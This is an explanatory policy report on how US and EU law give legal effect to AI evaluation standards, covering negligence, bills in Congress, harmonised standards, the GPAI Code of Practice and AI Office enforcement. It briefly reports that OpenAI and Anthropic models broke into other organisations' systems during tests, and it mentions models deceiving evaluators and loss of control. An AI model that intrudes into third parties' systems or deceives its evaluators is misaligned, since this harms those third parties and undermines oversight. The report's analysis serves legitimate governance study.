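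Under one test for negligence, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss (*B* < *P* × *L*). Suppose that sealing off a test network costs $200,000 and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.008 × $50 million, or $400,000, so a careful developer would pay for it. Courts rarely have such neat figures, but guidance that recommends sealed networks at least shows that the precaution was known and that experts thought it worth the cost.

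Following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tug companies didn't provide them either. An AI developer could likewise follow industry custom and still be held liable if the whole industry was careless. Departing from guidance doesn't prove negligence either, since the developer may have used a better method.

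California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, may test some of these ideas. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI* (2026), the state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the July attack on Hugging Face foreseeable. No court has decided whether OpenAI is liable. Whatever the legal grounds, both sides will probably argue about what a competent developer would have known and done.

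The date of each document would matter in such an argument. The federal guidance on isolating agents came out in October 2026, three months after the attack, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known in July. Older documents are more useful to the state. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025), which builds on NIST's framework, came out eighteen months before the attack. It lists losing control of an AI system in a real-world setting as a possible source of severe harm, and calls for red teaming and for controls that reduce risk throughout a model's life.

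Barrett and colleagues describe their most important steps as "minimum expectations", which a claimant's lawyer could quote to a jury. But the full phrase refers to users of their profile, so a developer that never adopted the profile could reply that a group of Berkeley researchers had no authority to set a minimum for everyone else. The developer could also argue that "risk-reduction controls" is too vague to show which control was missing. A specific practice, such as allowing an agent to connect only to listed addresses, is much easier to hold against a defendant.

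The prospect of lawsuits can also discourage good guidance. If plaintiffs may cite every recommendation in court as a minimum standard, companies have a reason to lobby for softer wording in NIST drafts and to keep their own best practices private. Guidelines could reduce that risk by distinguishing steps that nearly every evaluator can take from those that are still experimental. AI 800-2 already does some of this by labelling certain methods as emerging practices.

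### Three proposals in Congress

Congress could replace much of this patchwork with a regulator. By early December 2026, members had made three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, and give the government power to block dangerous models. They would also leave stronger state laws in place.

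| Proposal | How it would set test requirements | What would happen to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations as part of an approval process | It would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
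| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | It would be liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

Under the MONITOR Act, tests could become compulsory in practice even if the statute named none, because developers would have to satisfy whoever grants approval. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers freer, but they could find it hard to predict whether a model would be blocked, because no binding standards would govern the decision. Developers had that problem in June 2026, when the government used export controls against Anthropic.

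The SAFE AI Act would let evaluators see information that a company might leave out of a report, such as failed tests. If its liability rule applied however careful developers had been, they could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed NIST's guidance, although following it might still prevent accidents. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, and the best models could change substantially in that time.

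The 1995 act would presumably apply to the new regulator as it does to other agencies. Unless Congress said otherwise, the regulator would have to prefer a suitable consensus standard to one it wrote itself, and the companies on the standards committees would have helped write that consensus standard.

### One practice through every route

The benefits agency's vendor still doesn't want to report its 3-point margin. Whether anyone can make it do so depends on the route.

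| Route | What could oblige the vendor to report the margin | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 alone | Nothing | Nobody |
| 1995 act and Circular A-119 | Nothing directly, but an agency may have to prefer a standard that includes the practice | OMB receives the agency's explanation if it departs |
| Regulation | A rule that incorporates a standard requiring margins | The regulator |
| GSA clause | Nothing directly, though the government can run its own tests | The contracting officer |
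| Specific contract term | The vendor's signature | The agency |
| USAi | A condition for appearing on the platform, if GSA set one | GSA |
| Texas defence | Nothing, though good test records could support the defence | The attorney general decides whether to sue |
| California and New York laws | A large developer's own published promise about catastrophic risk | The state attorney general |
| Negligence | Nothing in advance, but a misleading score could become evidence after it caused harm | The injured party |
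| Proposals in Congress | A requirement set by the new regulator | The regulator |

Several of these routes would not apply to the vendor. A firm with $20 million in revenue is too small for the strictest California duties, and a score for summarising benefit claims has little to do with catastrophic risk anyway. A negligence claim would also be difficult, because someone who lost a benefit over a bad summary would have to show that the missing margin led the agency to buy or trust the assistant, and that the agency would otherwise have caught the error.

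The contract term is the only route the agency can use immediately and on its own. The agency could require the vendor to report, for every accuracy score, the number of claims tested, how it chose them and a 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy. The agency could reject a report that left these out. If the vendor knowingly made up the figures to get paid, the government could sue under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

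That sentence would bind one vendor in one purchase. The next agency would have to know to ask for it, and a private insurer buying the same assistant might have only the vendor's advertising to rely on. GSA could reach far more buyers by adding the sentence to its standard clause when it begins formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comments.

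## How European law gives standards legal effect

In the US, the benefits agency had to write its request for a margin of error into a contract. The EU has a standing procedure for giving voluntary technical standards legal effect. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have used it for decades, and the AI Act extends it to AI.

### From a legal duty to a presumption of conformity

Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk and will require it to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't say what level is appropriate. Harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests to support a particular law, are meant to supply the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the steps:

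1. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Commission staff attend its meetings as observers and advisers but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. An annex to the standard shows which clause covers which legal requirement.
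5. A firm that follows the cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

If the recruitment firm could show that it had followed a cited standard, an inspector would have to prove that the software broke the law anyway. Without a cited standard, the firm would have to persuade the inspector that it had tested the software on suitable job applications and that the error rate was acceptable. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a standard on accuracy would not help the firm show that people can properly oversee the software.

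A firm can ignore the standard and prove compliance another way. A large company with its own lawyers and statisticians might do so, but a firm of twenty people will probably follow the standard because that costs less.

Harmonised standards are also more closely tied to the law than other voluntary standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that they are part of EU law. It ruled that the public interest in reading four of them, three on toy safety, outweighed the Commission's reasons for withholding them.

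### What happens when a standard is late or inadequate

JTC 21 is well behind schedule. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member states, gives the Commission's original deadline as April 2025 and the next as August 2026, and projects delivery in late 2026.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the exceptional measures the standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the working groups commented on them. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, CEN and CENELEC would skip the final vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version. This saves time, but a real fault identified during the enquiry could remain in the published standard.

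The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises, documents and controls its work. The recruitment firm could use it to set up a testing procedure, but the standard does not specify how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already calls the standard harmonised, but the Commission must still review and cite it before it creates a presumption of conformity.

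JTC 21 had published 18 documents of all kinds by July 2026 and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet. Standards on risk management, bias, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity were still in development.

If a standard is late, the Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, and firms that follow them also gain a presumption of conformity. If a standard is inadequate, the Commission can refuse to cite it, and member states can object to one it has already cited. Once a legal duty applies, firms must comply with it whether or not a standard exists.

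The EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason. The rules for uses such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Firms would have struggled to comply without standards, so the postponement is understandable. However, it also shows that a slow committee can delay legal protection for people whom the software unfairly rejects. Companies on the committee may therefore benefit from its delays, although AI standards are hard to write and can be late even if nobody is stalling.

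The Omnibus also addresses the gap between companies that understand a model and companies that know how people will use it. If the recruitment firm built its product by adapting another company's general-purpose assistant, the original provider must tell the firm about the assistant's known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, give it technical access for testing and validation. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

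### The duty to evaluate general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The rules become enforceable for older models in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect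 the model from theft.

Nobody has yet written a harmonised standard containing those protocols. The Commission says the standards in development are for high-risk systems, and Luxembourg's list of JTC 21's major projects includes none specifically for general-purpose models. Until there is a standard, developers can use the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission.

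The Code has less legal weight than a cited standard. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have nevertheless confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other means. A developer that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in the Act and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

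### What the Code requires from an evaluation

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). Developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen, such as a criminal group using the model to break into a hospital's network. They then analyse the risk by testing the model and gathering other information.

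The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) often requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk. So a simple benchmark might be enough for a model that is very poor at chemistry, but not for one that scores nearly as well as a chemist.

Evaluators also have to try hard to bring out the model's abilities. Their methods must reduce the chance that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them, and must match what a likely attacker could do, according to the summary in *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. For example, evaluators can give the model more time to reason, better tools or further training.

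The number of attempts allowed can greatly change a reported result. The Institute found that a developer had reported some CBRN results as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 67% matters for an attacker who can check the answers and try again, but the 20% is more relevant if each failed attempt would ruin expensive materials or alert the police.

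The Code generally requires testing by independent outside evaluators as well as by the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it could not find qualified evaluators despite reasonable efforts.

The first exception saves money when a developer releases a slightly changed version of a well-tested model. But whether two models are comparable depends partly on benchmark scores, which can miss a new ability. Small increases in risk could also add up, as they do with a moving baseline. The second exception is hard to avoid while qualified evaluators are scarce, though a developer might also fail to find one because it offered too little money or time.

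Outside evaluators need enough access to test a model properly. The Institute's examples of such access include the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. A developer could therefore describe its access as appropriate whether it gave evaluators a month with an unprotected model or a week with the public chatbot.

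A harmonised standard could fill this kind of gap, for instance by setting minimum access for each type of test. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has held a workshop on who is qualified and independent enough to evaluate them, and published a report on it.

Developers describe their general approach in a Safety and Security Framework and their findings about a particular model in a Model Report. They submit both to the AI Office through a confidential online system. The Model Report is due before release, but the developer does not need the Office's approval to release the model. The public gets less information, because the Code asks developers to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

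### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The drafting had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill, but they did not vote on the text clause by clause. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the working groups and draft the Code. The chairs of the safety chapter say the drafting took nine months, which is much faster than JTC 21 works.

Companies could influence the text in more than one way. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that everyone in the plenary could join the working group discussions, and offers dedicated workshops to developers of general-purpose models. The chairs also planned workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models. Consulting developers separately made sense because they know most about how their models work, but it also let them argue for weaker duties without their critics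 in the room. The Commission published successive drafts, so outsiders could at least see what had changed.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and complained that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It has to show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

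Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. A code written to explain a law can add to it, but Meta also had a commercial reason to prefer fewer duties. In 2026, Meta signed the voluntary White House Accord. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories.

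### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself, order changes and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

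The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

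In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the case the first test of the rules. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

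Bot Mutiny adds that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission could reply that a developer's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the Code does treat evaluation as part of that entire lifecycle. If the exemption took precedence over this duty, the Act would do little about the risk that a test itself harms someone.

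The Office may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could read the Model Reports, but they would be far too few to repeat many of the tests, let alone run human uplift trials. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

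By early December 2026 the Commission had sent requests but had not announced a fine against a general-purpose model developer under the Act, so it is too early to say how strictly it will interpret the Code. If the Commission accepted any reasonable-looking report, developers would be nearly as free as they are under a voluntary guideline.

### The same document in Europe and the US

The legal force of a voluntary document can depend on which side of the Atlantic a company sells its product.

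| Document | Effect under the EU's AI Act | Effect in the US |
|---|---|---|
| European standard cited by the Commission | Presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers | None by itself, but a contract can require it |
| Code of Practice | An accepted way to show compliance, without the presumption | None by itself, but a large developer could promise to follow it in the framework California requires |
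| ISO/IEC standard | No presumption unless CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission cites it | Federal agencies may have to prefer it |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | None by itself, but it could help show what the state of the art is | None by itself, but it can inform contracts and negligence cases |

NIST's planned TEVV standard could gain legal effect in Europe if SC 42 published it as an ISO/IEC standard. CEN and CENELEC could then adopt it in full under their agreements with the international bodies, and the Commission could cite it. If the Commission did, firms would gain a presumption of conformity in Europe partly by following what began as a US agency's advice, such as advice that evaluators report uncertainty.

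That is a long way off. The Commission would first have to request a standard that covers the relevant duties, and it might find NIST's text too general, as it found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for quality management.

European law can also make companies' promises enforceable. Lawfare describes a procedure, similar to one in EU competition law, that lets a developer under investigation offer commitments to resolve the case. Once the Commission makes those commitments binding, it can fine the developer for breaking them. Under the White House Accord, by contrast, a company that fails to hire an auditor has broken only a public promise.

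### Whether firms will use the European tests worldwide

Some people expect companies to apply EU rules everywhere because one process is simpler to run than several. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might show which norms will shape expectations worldwide.

The argument is fairly strong for tests of the model itself. A developer usually sells the same model in Europe and the United States, so it can run a biology uplift trial once and use the result wherever it sells the model. Several of the largest US developers have signed the Code, and California and New York also require large developers to publish safety frameworks, so one set of evaluations could support several legal duties.

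The argument is weaker for the systems that companies build with those models. The recruitment firm could sell a version with the record-keeping the Act requires in Europe and a version without it in the US. Even a model developer could delay its European release until it finished the required tests, or add a safeguard only for European users.

The existing evidence can't settle whether European law affects testing outside Europe. Many signatories were already testing for biological and cyber risks before the Code, so a test they now run everywhere isn't necessarily an effect of the law. Better evidence would be a test that developers introduced because of the Code and also used for models they did not sell in Europe. Lane's method for measuring the effect of standards would need the same kind of comparison.

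The US government may also resist. NIST's centre for advanced AI has a duty to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and a trade dispute could make the Commission more cautious about fining a US developer. But the centre and the EU both helped produce the international network's guide to benchmarks, so they can agree on test methods even when they disagree about who should have to use them.

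A hospital in Chicago could benefit from the European rules if a developer finds a fault during an evaluation for the AI Office and repairs it for all customers. But the hospital has no right to read the confidential Model Report. If it wants to know how the developer tested the model, it still has to ask for this information in its contract.
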